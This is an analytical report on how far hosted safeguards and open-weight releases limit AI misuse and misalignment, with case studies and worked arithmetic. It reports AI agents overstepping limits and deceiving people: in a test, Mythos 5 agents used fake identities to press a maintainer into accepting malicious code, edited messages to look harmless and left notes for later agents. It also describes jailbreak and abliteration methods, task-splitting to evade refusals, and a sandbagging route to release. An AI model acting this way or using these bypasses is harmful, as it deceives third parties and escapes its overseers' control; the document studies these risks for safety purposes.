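Outsiders probably add the most when they have something the developer lacks. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 system by Boiko and colleagues that connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment. It could take a single instruction, such as a request to make ibuprofen, and then search the web, plan a procedure, and write code for a liquid-handling robot. An AI company can test whether its model gives good advice about chemistry, but it cannot try the model with every instrument and private dataset that outsiders have.

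The people with the best laboratories usually need a model's help least. A state weapons programme could add a great deal to a released model but might have managed without it, whereas a lone extremist needs the help but can add very little. The greatest danger is likely to come from people in between, such as a small group with expertise and some equipment but too few staff.

Outsiders can also keep improving a model after it has been tested. A test in January cannot include a technique that somebody invents in June, and a model may stay in use for years. With hosted access, the developer can test again and withdraw the model if the results are bad. Davidson and colleagues thought such monitoring could reduce the need for a large safety buffer. If the weights are public, the buffer has to cover every improvement people will make for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

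Improvements by outside developers matter most for a model just below a dangerous level of ability, because a model far below that level stays harmless even after a tenfold gain, and one above it is already dangerous without their work. How close a model is to that level may be the hardest thing to know, especially for abilities such as resisting removal, which no one has measured in the real world.

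A contest could measure what outsiders add before a release. The developer would give a varied group of outsiders monitored access to the model and pay them to beat its own agents on tasks relevant to a catastrophe, such as spreading through a closed network while defenders try to remove them. To answer the counterfactual question, the company would also need a team that kept improving its own agents without seeing the outsiders' work. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

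| Best agent built on the model | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| By the company's separate team | 20% | 35% |
| By outsiders | 25% | 50% |

The model would have scored 20 per cent on the company's first test, 30 points below what outsiders eventually reached. The company would have made half of that improvement itself. Outsiders added the other 15 points, which a safety buffer based only on the company's own progress would not have covered.

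Such a contest would be hard to run well. Engineers inside and outside the company read the same papers, so the separate team would soon learn what others were doing. The prize would have to be large enough to attract specialists. People who intend to attack someone would not enter, or would keep their best ideas to themselves, so the outsiders' score would be a lower bound on what outsiders could achieve. Developers' own tests would be a fair guide to what they were releasing if that score stayed close to the company's across several models. If outsiders kept winning by a wide margin, developers would need to withhold models well before their own agents looked dangerous.

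## Hosted access: what safeguards stop and what agents have done

A developer that offers hosted access can keep watching a model after release, because every step of an outsider's agent passes through the developer's servers. But the developer sees only the text that the scaffold sends, which may reveal nothing about what the user is trying to do.

### Layers of protection

Developers train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. They also run filters, or classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. They monitor accounts by reviewing past activity, sometimes across many sessions. They use identity checks to control who can open an account, ban people who break the rules, and can withdraw a model from everyone if nothing else works. These safeguards can also be combined. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider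 range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

Every layer has gaps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how people misused its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026:

| Layer | A case in which it fell short |
|---|---|
| Refusals | Claude went on playing invented people on dating apps, even in a few cases where its own reasoning had noted the harm |
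| Filters | A platform for virologists sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model |
| Monitoring | The same platform reached Claude through a service that kept no record of conversations |
| Identity checks | Resellers opened thousands of accounts under false identities, and criminals used access keys stolen from paying customers |
| Bans | The virology platform's operator was back within days |
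| Withdrawal of a model | When Anthropic retired the old model that a bird flu researcher was using, the researcher switched to another |

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often each layer works.

Several imperfect layers can stop most attempts. If refusals miss 30 per cent of dangerous requests, filters miss 20 per cent and monitoring misses 50 per cent, and the failures are independent, 3 per cent get through (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5). But a good cover story may work on more than one layer. If every request that gets past the refusals also gets past the filters, and monitoring still misses half of those, 15 per cent get through.

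### Harmless steps in a harmful project

These safeguards work less well against agents because a scaffold can divide a harmful project into steps that look harmless. In the dating case, a studio in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio advertised its service as fully human. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play because neither the advertising nor the payments appeared in it.

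Monitoring can help by combining clues that are too weak to act on separately. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and attackers are twice as likely as other users to make a certain kind of request. If a user makes *k* such requests, and each is independent evidence, then:

*odds that the user is an attacker ≈ 2^k to 10,000*

After one request, the odds that a user is an attacker are 1 to 5,000, so a developer that banned everyone who made one would ban thousands of innocent customers for each attacker. The odds rise to about 1 to 10 after 10 requests and about 100 to 1 after 20. If an attacker spreads the 20 requests evenly over ten accounts, the odds for each account are only 1 to 2,500, unless the developer can tell that the accounts belong to the same user.

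This method fails if innocent users make the same requests as often as malicious ones. Companies pay security testers to break into their systems, for example, and a tester's agent may take the same steps as a thief's. Watching more requests then doesn't change the odds that the user is malicious, so the developer has to find out who the user is.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

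People chose the targets and approved the most important decisions, such as when to attack and which data to take. Claude looked for weaknesses, broke in, sorted the stolen data by its value to spies, and kept notes that let another operator take over. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, it spent 2 to 6 hours on a victim's database, while the human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

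Claude's refusal training did not prevent the campaign. The operators claimed to work for security companies testing their clients' defences, and their scaffold gave Claude small tasks that each seemed legitimate. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it found them, alerted the authorities and notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate.

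The bans stopped the group from using those accounts, and records on its servers helped Anthropic identify the victims. But a ban cannot recover stolen data or remove an intruder from a victim's network, and Anthropic saw evidence that the group had already handed its access to other teams for longer operations. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the group's way of working spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and free software reproduced much of the scaffold.

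The campaign may have been less autonomous than the 80 to 90 per cent figure suggests. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and its report names no victims and includes no technical traces that other investigators could check. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since the report recommends Claude for defence against such attacks. The percentage measures how much of the work Claude did, not how important that work was, and a person may need only a few minutes for an important step such as choosing a good target. The speed of the requests, which Anthropic cites as proof of autonomy, shows only that nobody typed each command, and ordinary hacking software is fast too. Most of the tools were existing free programs.

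Claude was also unreliable. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. These doubts affect how much of the break-ins can be attributed to the model, but they matter less for judging the safeguards, because a hostile group was still able to use Claude in real attacks until Anthropic noticed.

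### Bans, stolen keys and finished work

GTG-1002 was unusually ambitious, but many other people have tried to use Claude for hacking. Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

Some attackers no longer need their own accounts. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. The activist took about 140,000 records from one platform, and the data included people's political opinions. According to Anthropic, a stolen key gives an attacker free computing and makes the activity look like the legitimate owner's. Closing the account hurts that owner, and the attacker can switch to another stolen key.

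Banning an account also doesn't undo the work that the model has already done. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, partly because the group hid its goals and split the work across sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test apparently failed, because within hours the group asked Claude to help find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that did not need Claude.

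An agent's user may also be the victim. OpenClaw, a free scaffold that became popular in early 2026, runs on the user's computer and can connect to a hosted model, much as AutoGPT did. Anthropic lists prompt injection of OpenClaw agents among the methods of opportunistic criminals. Filters for malicious users may miss these attacks, because the account holder has done nothing wrong. Alarming messages on Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened at about the same time, are much weaker evidence of danger. A person can tell an agent what to post, and a post about escaping human control doesn't show that the agent tried to escape.

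### Five biological cases

Hosted access lets a developer discover misuse that nobody else would see. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic was able to find and ban them partly because its models run on a system it oversees.

Anthropic described five such cases in September 2026. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Much of their research could lead to better vaccines or medicines, but some could also make a disease or toxin more dangerous.

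In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, to be carried out by a military institute, aimed to find changes that would help the chikungunya virus spread and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer its services. It banned the accounts, but the operator soon returned and changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to models with fewer restrictions. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit documents that described it in less alarming terms.

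The filters were more useful in a bird flu case. They blocked dangerous work on Anthropic's better models, so the researcher spent weeks using two of the weakest. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help with data analysis and planning.

In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to write an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The filters allowed this because the project was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help somebody strengthen one. In the last two cases, which concerned venoms and toxins, the filters let most of the work through by design. Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known biological weapons, but these researchers were experts designing new compounds that might also be medicines.

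These cases suggest that a filter's success rate overstates its effect. Suppose a developer blocks 90 out of 100 dangerous requests, but the users get equally good answers to 60 of the blocked requests from other companies' models. The filter has then prevented only 30 answers. Anthropic's better filters would matter more if every comparable model had them.

Anthropic concludes that filters alone cannot separate legitimate biological work from harmful work. It wants developers to verify who their users are, keep enough data to detect misuse, and offer advanced biological abilities only to trusted users. It says the cases are not evidence that Claude is about to contribute to a biological attack. The cases are even further from an existential catastrophe than from such an attack.

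### Tests with the filters off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models without their filters to find out the most they can do. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent was supposed to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The agents had access to the real internet so they could download tools.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent).

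In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real harm from any of the runs. But AISI says that in several cases the agents nearly succeeded, and that the outcome depended on people being alert.

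The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI discovered them on the last day, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. The exercise had no real-time monitoring.

The 10 runs are a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would do the same. AISI had switched off the filters, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not finish the task without exceeding its limits. The instructions listed some systems as off-limits but, as OpenAI notes, did not specify what the agents could use the internet for. AISI also cannot yet tell when the agents realised they were dealing with real people.

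The 10 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for other agents, and later agents found them and reused the accounts it had created. Some of the later incidents might not have happened without the first, so Mythos 5's rate of 21 per cent may partly reflect one agent's influence on later ones.

The exercise shows that a model can deceive real people without anyone telling it to. A second tester disclosed similar incidents on the same day. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the models in these tests sometimes compromised outside systems.

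AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations, where its agents could not reach real people, and found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

OpenAI's own tests had suggested that Astra was less dangerous than Sol, the opposite of AISI's result. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. In a simulation of about 54,000 internal OpenAI programming tasks, Astra received 34 severe flags and Sol received 73. Both results could be correct, because a model may stay within its limits on routine work but exceed them when a hard task seems to require it.

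A score of zero does not rule out failures in wider use. An agent that behaves well in all of 100 independent runs could have a failure rate as high as 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, which would mean 30,000 failures in a million runs. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable.

### Release to selected users

Developers can reduce the risk from malicious users by offering a model, or its most dangerous abilities, only to people they choose. In September 2026, Anthropic said Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 were not available to the public. OpenAI also restricted GPT-6 Cyber and Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. In OpenAI's assessment, Astra had broken through a browser's defences and taken over the computer it was running on, and had gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

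Selected access can also help defenders. According to CBS News, when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, safeguards on advanced closed models blocked some of its work because they misclassified it as an attack. The company used open-weight models instead. A developer that had already verified Hugging Face's identity could have relaxed the filters for it and kept them for everyone else.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models during the period its 2026 report covers. This early result is encouraging but hard to interpret. Anthropic may have found none because it controlled who could use Mythos, because the models had stronger safeguards, or because nobody noticed the misuse.

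Restricting a model also makes access to it more valuable to criminals. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It stole keys from at least one AI company but did not get the model. A developer that gives more organisations access also gives such groups more ways in. If 100 organisations have access, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of letting an attacker in, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. With hosted access, the developer can still cut the attacker off after discovering the intrusion.

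Selecting users protects much less against misalignment than against misuse. OpenAI says its safeguards for models like Astra must address unauthorised actions by the model as well as malicious people. Few users could be more trustworthy than AISI, a government institute that exists to make AI safer, yet Mythos 5 still tried to deceive outsiders while working for it.

A restriction on hacking also does not mean that the model could destroy civilisation without it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which Astra found and exploited several unknown flaws that Sol had missed. Astra did not solve most of the medium and hard challenges, or any at the highest level. Its abilities justify strict controls because attackers could use them to cause ordinary and perhaps mass-casualty harm, but those abilities fall well short of what a takeover would need.

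### Outsiders' incidents and the companies' own

Outsiders have already done more known damage with hosted models than AI companies' own agents have done by accident. But the two groups of incidents differ in almost every respect:

| | Outsiders' campaigns with Claude | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | AISI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided to attack | People | Agents | Agents |
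| Models involved | Mostly Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5 and, in one run, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Safeguards | Normal for customers | Weaker than for customers | Filters off |
| Known damage | Large thefts of personal data, extortion | Some private data taken | None found |
| Who noticed first | Anthropic, in the cases it reported | Hugging Face | AISI |

People chose the targets and wanted the result in the outsiders' cases, so those cases are mainly evidence about malicious actors. The July cases are evidence about misalignment, because the agents attacked third parties without being told to. AISI's test also shows that this can happen outside an AI company when an outsider has access to a strong model without its usual filters. AISI says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, but customers may not watch their agents as closely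 as a testing institute does.

A simple count of incidents would be misleading because outsiders run far more agents and get caught less often. If each run has the same chance of going wrong, then:

*known incidents = number of runs × incidents per run × share detected*

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Outsiders | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Known incidents | 30 | 3 |
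| Share detected | 1% | 50% |
| Estimated true incidents | 3,000 | 6 |
| Incidents per million runs | 3 | 6 |

In this example, outsiders cause 500 times as many incidents, but each of their runs is half as likely to go wrong as a run inside a company. If the developers detected 10 per cent of outsiders' incidents, the true total would fall to 300, and each outside run would be one-twentieth as likely to go wrong. The result depends heavily on the share detected, which nobody knows. A fair comparison must also allow for the companies' stronger models and looser restrictions.

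None of these incidents came close to an existential catastrophe. The outsiders' agents relied on people to choose their targets and on Anthropic to provide their model. No published account describes agents that kept running after people tried to shut them down, or that took lasting control of anything a whole society depends on. Hosted safeguards have therefore been tested against thieves, spies and weapons engineers, but not against an agent that could keep running after losing its account.

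To compare the two settings properly, developers would have to publish, for each model, how many agent runs they host and how many they conduct themselves. They would need to count incidents the same way in both settings, including those that did no harm. They could also run the same tasks with customer safeguards on and off to measure the safeguards' effect.

The share detected is harder to measure, but an independent group could estimate it by planting test cases. It might run 100 disguised projects through ordinary customer accounts and another 100 on the developer's internal systems, without telling either monitoring team when to expect them. The projects would look dangerous to an investigator but be unable to do damage. If the developer caught 20 of the customer projects and 60 of the internal ones, it could estimate much more accurately how many real incidents it had missed. The group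 could then see how long banned users took to return, and whether the developer recognised them.

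## Open weights: what changes when the model cannot be recalled

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot use planted cases to measure how much misuse it misses, because it cannot see how people use their copies. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than it appeared in testing, the developer cannot recall it.

### What publication removes and what it leaves

Publication also permanently ends the developer's filters and account bans, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pointed out in July 2026. Refusal training stays in the weights, but users can remove it. One popular method, called abliteration, compares the model's internal activity when it refuses a request with its activity when it complies, then edits the weights to suppress the difference. Most people don't need to do this themselves, because Hugging Face, which hosts a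 large public library of models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News.

People can also get past an open model's refusals through prompting, without altering the model. Mindgard, a security company, persuaded Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 that it was running in a safe test environment. Kimi then produced instructions for bombs and nerve agents, and wrote a prompt for a second AI agent with even fewer limits. This took a week. Instructions that look dangerous may not work, so this is poor evidence about what a terrorist could achieve. But if Mindgard had run Kimi on its own computers and kept quiet, Moonshot could not have known about it.

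Attackers still need hardware powerful enough to run an open model. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has about 750 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 750 gigabytes, roughly the combined memory of two dozen high-end gaming cards. Renting is much easier. AISI estimated that a long hacking exercise cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, compared with about $85 for the closed models it used as a benchmark. A company that rents out an open model can filter requests and ban customers, much as a developer can, so some users may still face safeguards after a model is published. Anyone who can afford to run the model privately, or can find a host that doesn't apply safeguards, can avoid them.

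Attackers also need whatever skills and materials the model cannot supply. Someone with a perfect plan for making a pathogen still has to grow it. And a developer can leave dangerous information out of the training data, so that removing the model's refusals does not reveal it.

How much it matters that nobody can recall the weights depends on how long copies stay in use and how soon a rival publishes an equally dangerous model. Suppose a model causes the same amount of harm each year, and people discover this six months after release. A developer that had kept the model hosted could withdraw it then. If the model were open and copies stayed in use for five years, they would do ten times as much harm. But if a rival published an equally dangerous model after one year, the later harm would have happened anyway, so the first release would be responsible for only one year of it. The calculation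 is worse for an existential catastrophe, because it only has to happen once.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to modify the larger one as a capable attacker would. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes the attacker is a machine learning expert who can spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch.

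The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and expert data. Because the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, they had another model insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot the errors. They trained a second version on 264 hacking puzzles. They gave it a computer terminal and the same kind of browser, but blocked websites that contained the answers.

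The researchers compared the results with o3's, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model at that level would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better than o3 on one test, worse on the others |
| Biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About level with o3; 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's open R1 model with browsing |
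| Professional hacking puzzles | Slightly better than before training, but within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No successes without hints |

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the original model never refused the hacking tests and the altered one usually ignored the browser. The altered model failed mainly by wasting time, mishandling its tools or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts against a private copy of some software, but would probably attract attention on a live network.

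OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI was judging its own product, but its method was much better than testing only the model's refusals, which any determined attacker would remove.

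The study probably underestimated what outsiders could do, because its scaffolds were simple and Wallace and colleagues cite evidence that better ones improve hacking. They also left out self-improvement, which they thought was far from the High level, and did not test whether the model could copy itself. The study is therefore useful evidence about mass-casualty harm in 2025, but very limited evidence about an agent escaping human control.

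OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. This result is discouraging for filtering, though removing nearly all the dangerous material might work better than removing half. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article, a recent preprint found that no existing method of protecting open models withstands every kind of tampering.

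### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Within a year, Chinese companies had published much stronger models. One of them, GLM-5.2, came out on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a test by SaferAI, a non-profit. CAISI found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models, which suggests that it blocked some. The two groups used different tests. Their disagreement hardly matters to a determined attacker because, as CAISI points out, anyone who runs the model privately can get around its safeguards.

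Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws and had at first given access only to selected security partners. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with those partners.

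Anthropic tested the published GLM-5.3, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete attacks by itself and has no meaningful safeguards. In a test on part of Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, a difference that could easily be chance. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes another experiment in which a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws. The model combined them into a working attack after eight hours. This cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention.

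Anthropic also tried several ways to get harmful hacking help from GLM-5.3:

| Approach | How often GLM-5.3 went along |
|---|---|
| Asking directly | It refused |
| Claiming to run an authorised security exercise | 64% |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it | 92% |
| Using an abliterated copy | 100% |

Fasano and colleagues report that these attacks did not succeed against Claude with its safeguards on. Closed weights have a real advantage here, because nobody outside Anthropic can abliterate Claude. But the comparison is not decisive, because the false claim of an authorised exercise worked on Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic's safeguards may have improved since then, though real attackers also have longer to experiment than the researchers did.

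Anthropic sells closed models that compete with cheaper open ones, and it published the report less than two months before its stock market debut. But the report's main finding about ability has independent support. Kumari notes that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking released so far, and put it about four months behind the best American models. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, disagrees with Anthropic in the wider dispute and wants the United States to develop more open models. He also has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

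These results concern ordinary harm from hacking, which could become much worse if attackers disabled hospitals or power stations. They matter for existential risk mainly because an agent has to break into computers to spread, and an agent with open weights can copy its model onto them, as the self-copying tests showed.

### A window of four to seven months

AISI measured the gap between open and closed models in two ways. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, and the open model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. It also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this test as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Most open models from 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

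In July, AISI warned that these figures did not show whether open models would match the sudden improvement it saw in Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3 matched that improvement on the Chrome test about four months after Mythos Preview appeared. One test doesn't show that the models are equal overall, but defenders would be unwise to plan for a longer gap.

They can use the time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A fix protects only the people who install it, however. The following table shows how many machines would still be exposed when an open model caught up, under two invented assumptions about how quickly people update them:

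| Speed of updating | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the remaining machines every month | 6% | 1% |
| Half of the remaining machines every three months | 40% | 20% |

Four months may be enough for a well-run company, but not for old industrial equipment that nobody updates. Defenders against biological attacks are even worse off, because governments cannot give everybody immunity to an unknown virus in four months. Governments could use a warning from closed models to tighten checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA, but only if the developers shared what they had learned and the governments moved unusually fast.

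### Compared with what?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that to show an open model adds risk, one has to compare it with closed models and with existing technology, such as search engines. They argue that critics of open weights often do not make this comparison.

Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a study from MIT that examined what users could learn about biological weapons from a language model but did not check what they could learn online. They point out that when the RAND Corporation and OpenAI made that comparison, neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet. The comparison is still necessary, but the reassuring result is now weaker evidence because both studies used models from 2024 or earlier. A study that finds no significant difference may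 also have been too small to detect one.

The comparison also has a weakness when many developers use it in turn. If each new open model is 10 per cent more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet after eight releases the best open model is more than twice as capable. This has begun to happen with hacking. GLM-5.2 was probably the leading open model in June, CAISI then found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better, and GLM-5.3 took the lead in August. Wallace and colleagues foresaw the problem and advised developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

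Marginal risk is still the right measure for a single release decision. If GLM-5.3 is already public, withholding a slightly weaker model protects almost nobody. The decision that matters belongs to whoever would be first to publish a model above some dangerous level, and that developer cannot justify the release by pointing to a comparable model that is already open.

### Defence, research and the dispersal of power

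The industry letter of July 2026 urges policymakers not to ban open weights. According to CBS News, the companies behind it accept that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that openness helps people find and fix flaws. Amodei of Anthropic, which did not sign, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as to make them easier.

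The letter's supporters have a good example in Hugging Face, which used open models to investigate the July break-in. Defenders who rely on hosted models need a developer's approval before an emergency begins, and small organisations may never get it.

The comparison with ordinary open software only partly supports the signatories. Linux users can make themselves safer by installing the repairs that volunteers write. But when researchers discover how to remove an open model's refusals, attackers will keep the old version even if the developer publishes a better one.

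Open weights let researchers study a model's internal workings and retrain it in ways that a hosted service may forbid. AISI says some of its own safety work requires this access. Such work could reveal a hidden goal that the developer missed, but by then the model would have spread too widely to recall.

Open weights also limit how much power a few companies can acquire. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) lists decentralised control among the benefits, along with outside oversight and faster progress. It still concludes that the risks of some models likely to appear soon could outweigh these benefits, and that developers should not open-source those models, at least initially. In 2026 Elizabeth Seger, by then at the Tony Blair Institute, told *MIT Technology Review* that preventing a mass concentration of power was the clearest argument for open models.

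How well open models protect against a seizure of power depends on how far they lag behind the leading closed models. If ability doubles every four months, a company with a lead of four to seven months has a model 2 to 3.4 times as capable as the best one others can download. If AI research became largely automated and ability doubled every month, the same lead would make its model 16 to 128 times as capable. The leading companies also own far more computers, so they could run many more copies. Open weights therefore offer the least protection during very rapid progress, when people would need it most.

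### Greenblatt's estimate

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) weighed these benefits against mass-casualty harm. He thought open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards had such abilities. He still thought publishing them would probably do more good than harm.

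An expected 100,000 deaths a year does not mean that 100,000 people would die every year. In most years nobody would, but occasionally an attack might start a pandemic. Greenblatt took COVID-19 as his guide, with about 30 million deaths, and guessed that open models would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". The multiplication gives a smaller number than his:

*0.1% × 30 million = 30,000 expected deaths a year*

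To reach 100,000 expected deaths, the added chance would have to be about 0.33 per cent, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. Greenblatt expects rare attacks to be far worse than typical ones, which may explain the difference. He calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many people would attempt an attack with at least slight competence. One widely publicised attack might inspire others. Some of his readers thought the risk was overstated, since terrorists rarely use even the cheap and destructive methods they already have, while another thought 0.1 per cent was too low.

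He accepted the deaths because he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent and thought open weights would reduce it slightly. Researchers outside the companies could do more safety work, and the public would understand better what AI can do. There are about 8 billion people, so:

*100,000 ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 80,000*

If release lowered the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 80,000 (0.00125 percentage points), it would save more of the people now alive than it killed in a year. If the deaths continued for five years, the reduction would have to exceed 1 in 16,000. That is still far smaller than 30 per cent, and anyone who also counts future generations would accept an even smaller reduction.

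By the same arithmetic, if publishing the weights instead raised the probability of extinction by 1 in 80,000, the expected loss of life would double. Nobody can measure changes that small, so Greenblatt's conclusion depends on whether open weights raise or lower the overall chance of a takeover. He gives reasons for both. Outsiders could use the weights to advance AI in general, which he thinks is probably bad, but open models might also take income from the biggest companies and slow them down.

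One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models, and worked mostly with smaller ones that became dangerous later. If so, a developer could publish small models and keep most of the benefit. People who replied conceded that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use bigger models as their tools improved. Another reader described a route to extinction in which a dangerous model deliberately does badly on its safety tests, the developer publishes it, and it then spreads by itself. Being able to recall a model would be most useful in this case, if anyone noticed in time.

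Greenblatt called release "a large tax in blood" and did not recommend that anyone campaign for it. Like Alexander, he also advised people worried about extinction not to spend their influence campaigning against it. He said the benefits of release would be much smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. A developer could therefore provide much of the benefit without publishing the weights.

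### Have open models passed his thresholds?

By late 2026, open-weight models had probably reached the level of capability whose harm Greenblatt estimated. He wrote after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, would significantly help novices make biological weapons. SaferAI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the closed models of 2026 on biology tasks. No AI-assisted pandemic has followed, but that is hardly evidence against his estimate, which put the chance at a fraction of a per cent a year.

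He named higher levels of ability at which he would probably oppose publication:

| Threshold | Evidence on open models in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Speeding up progress in AI algorithms about 1.5 times | No clear measurement |
| Replicating and adapting without human help | Copied themselves between poorly defended test machines; long-term survival against defenders not shown |
| Significantly speeding up research on biological weapons | Strong on some biology tests, but no clear measurement of this ability |

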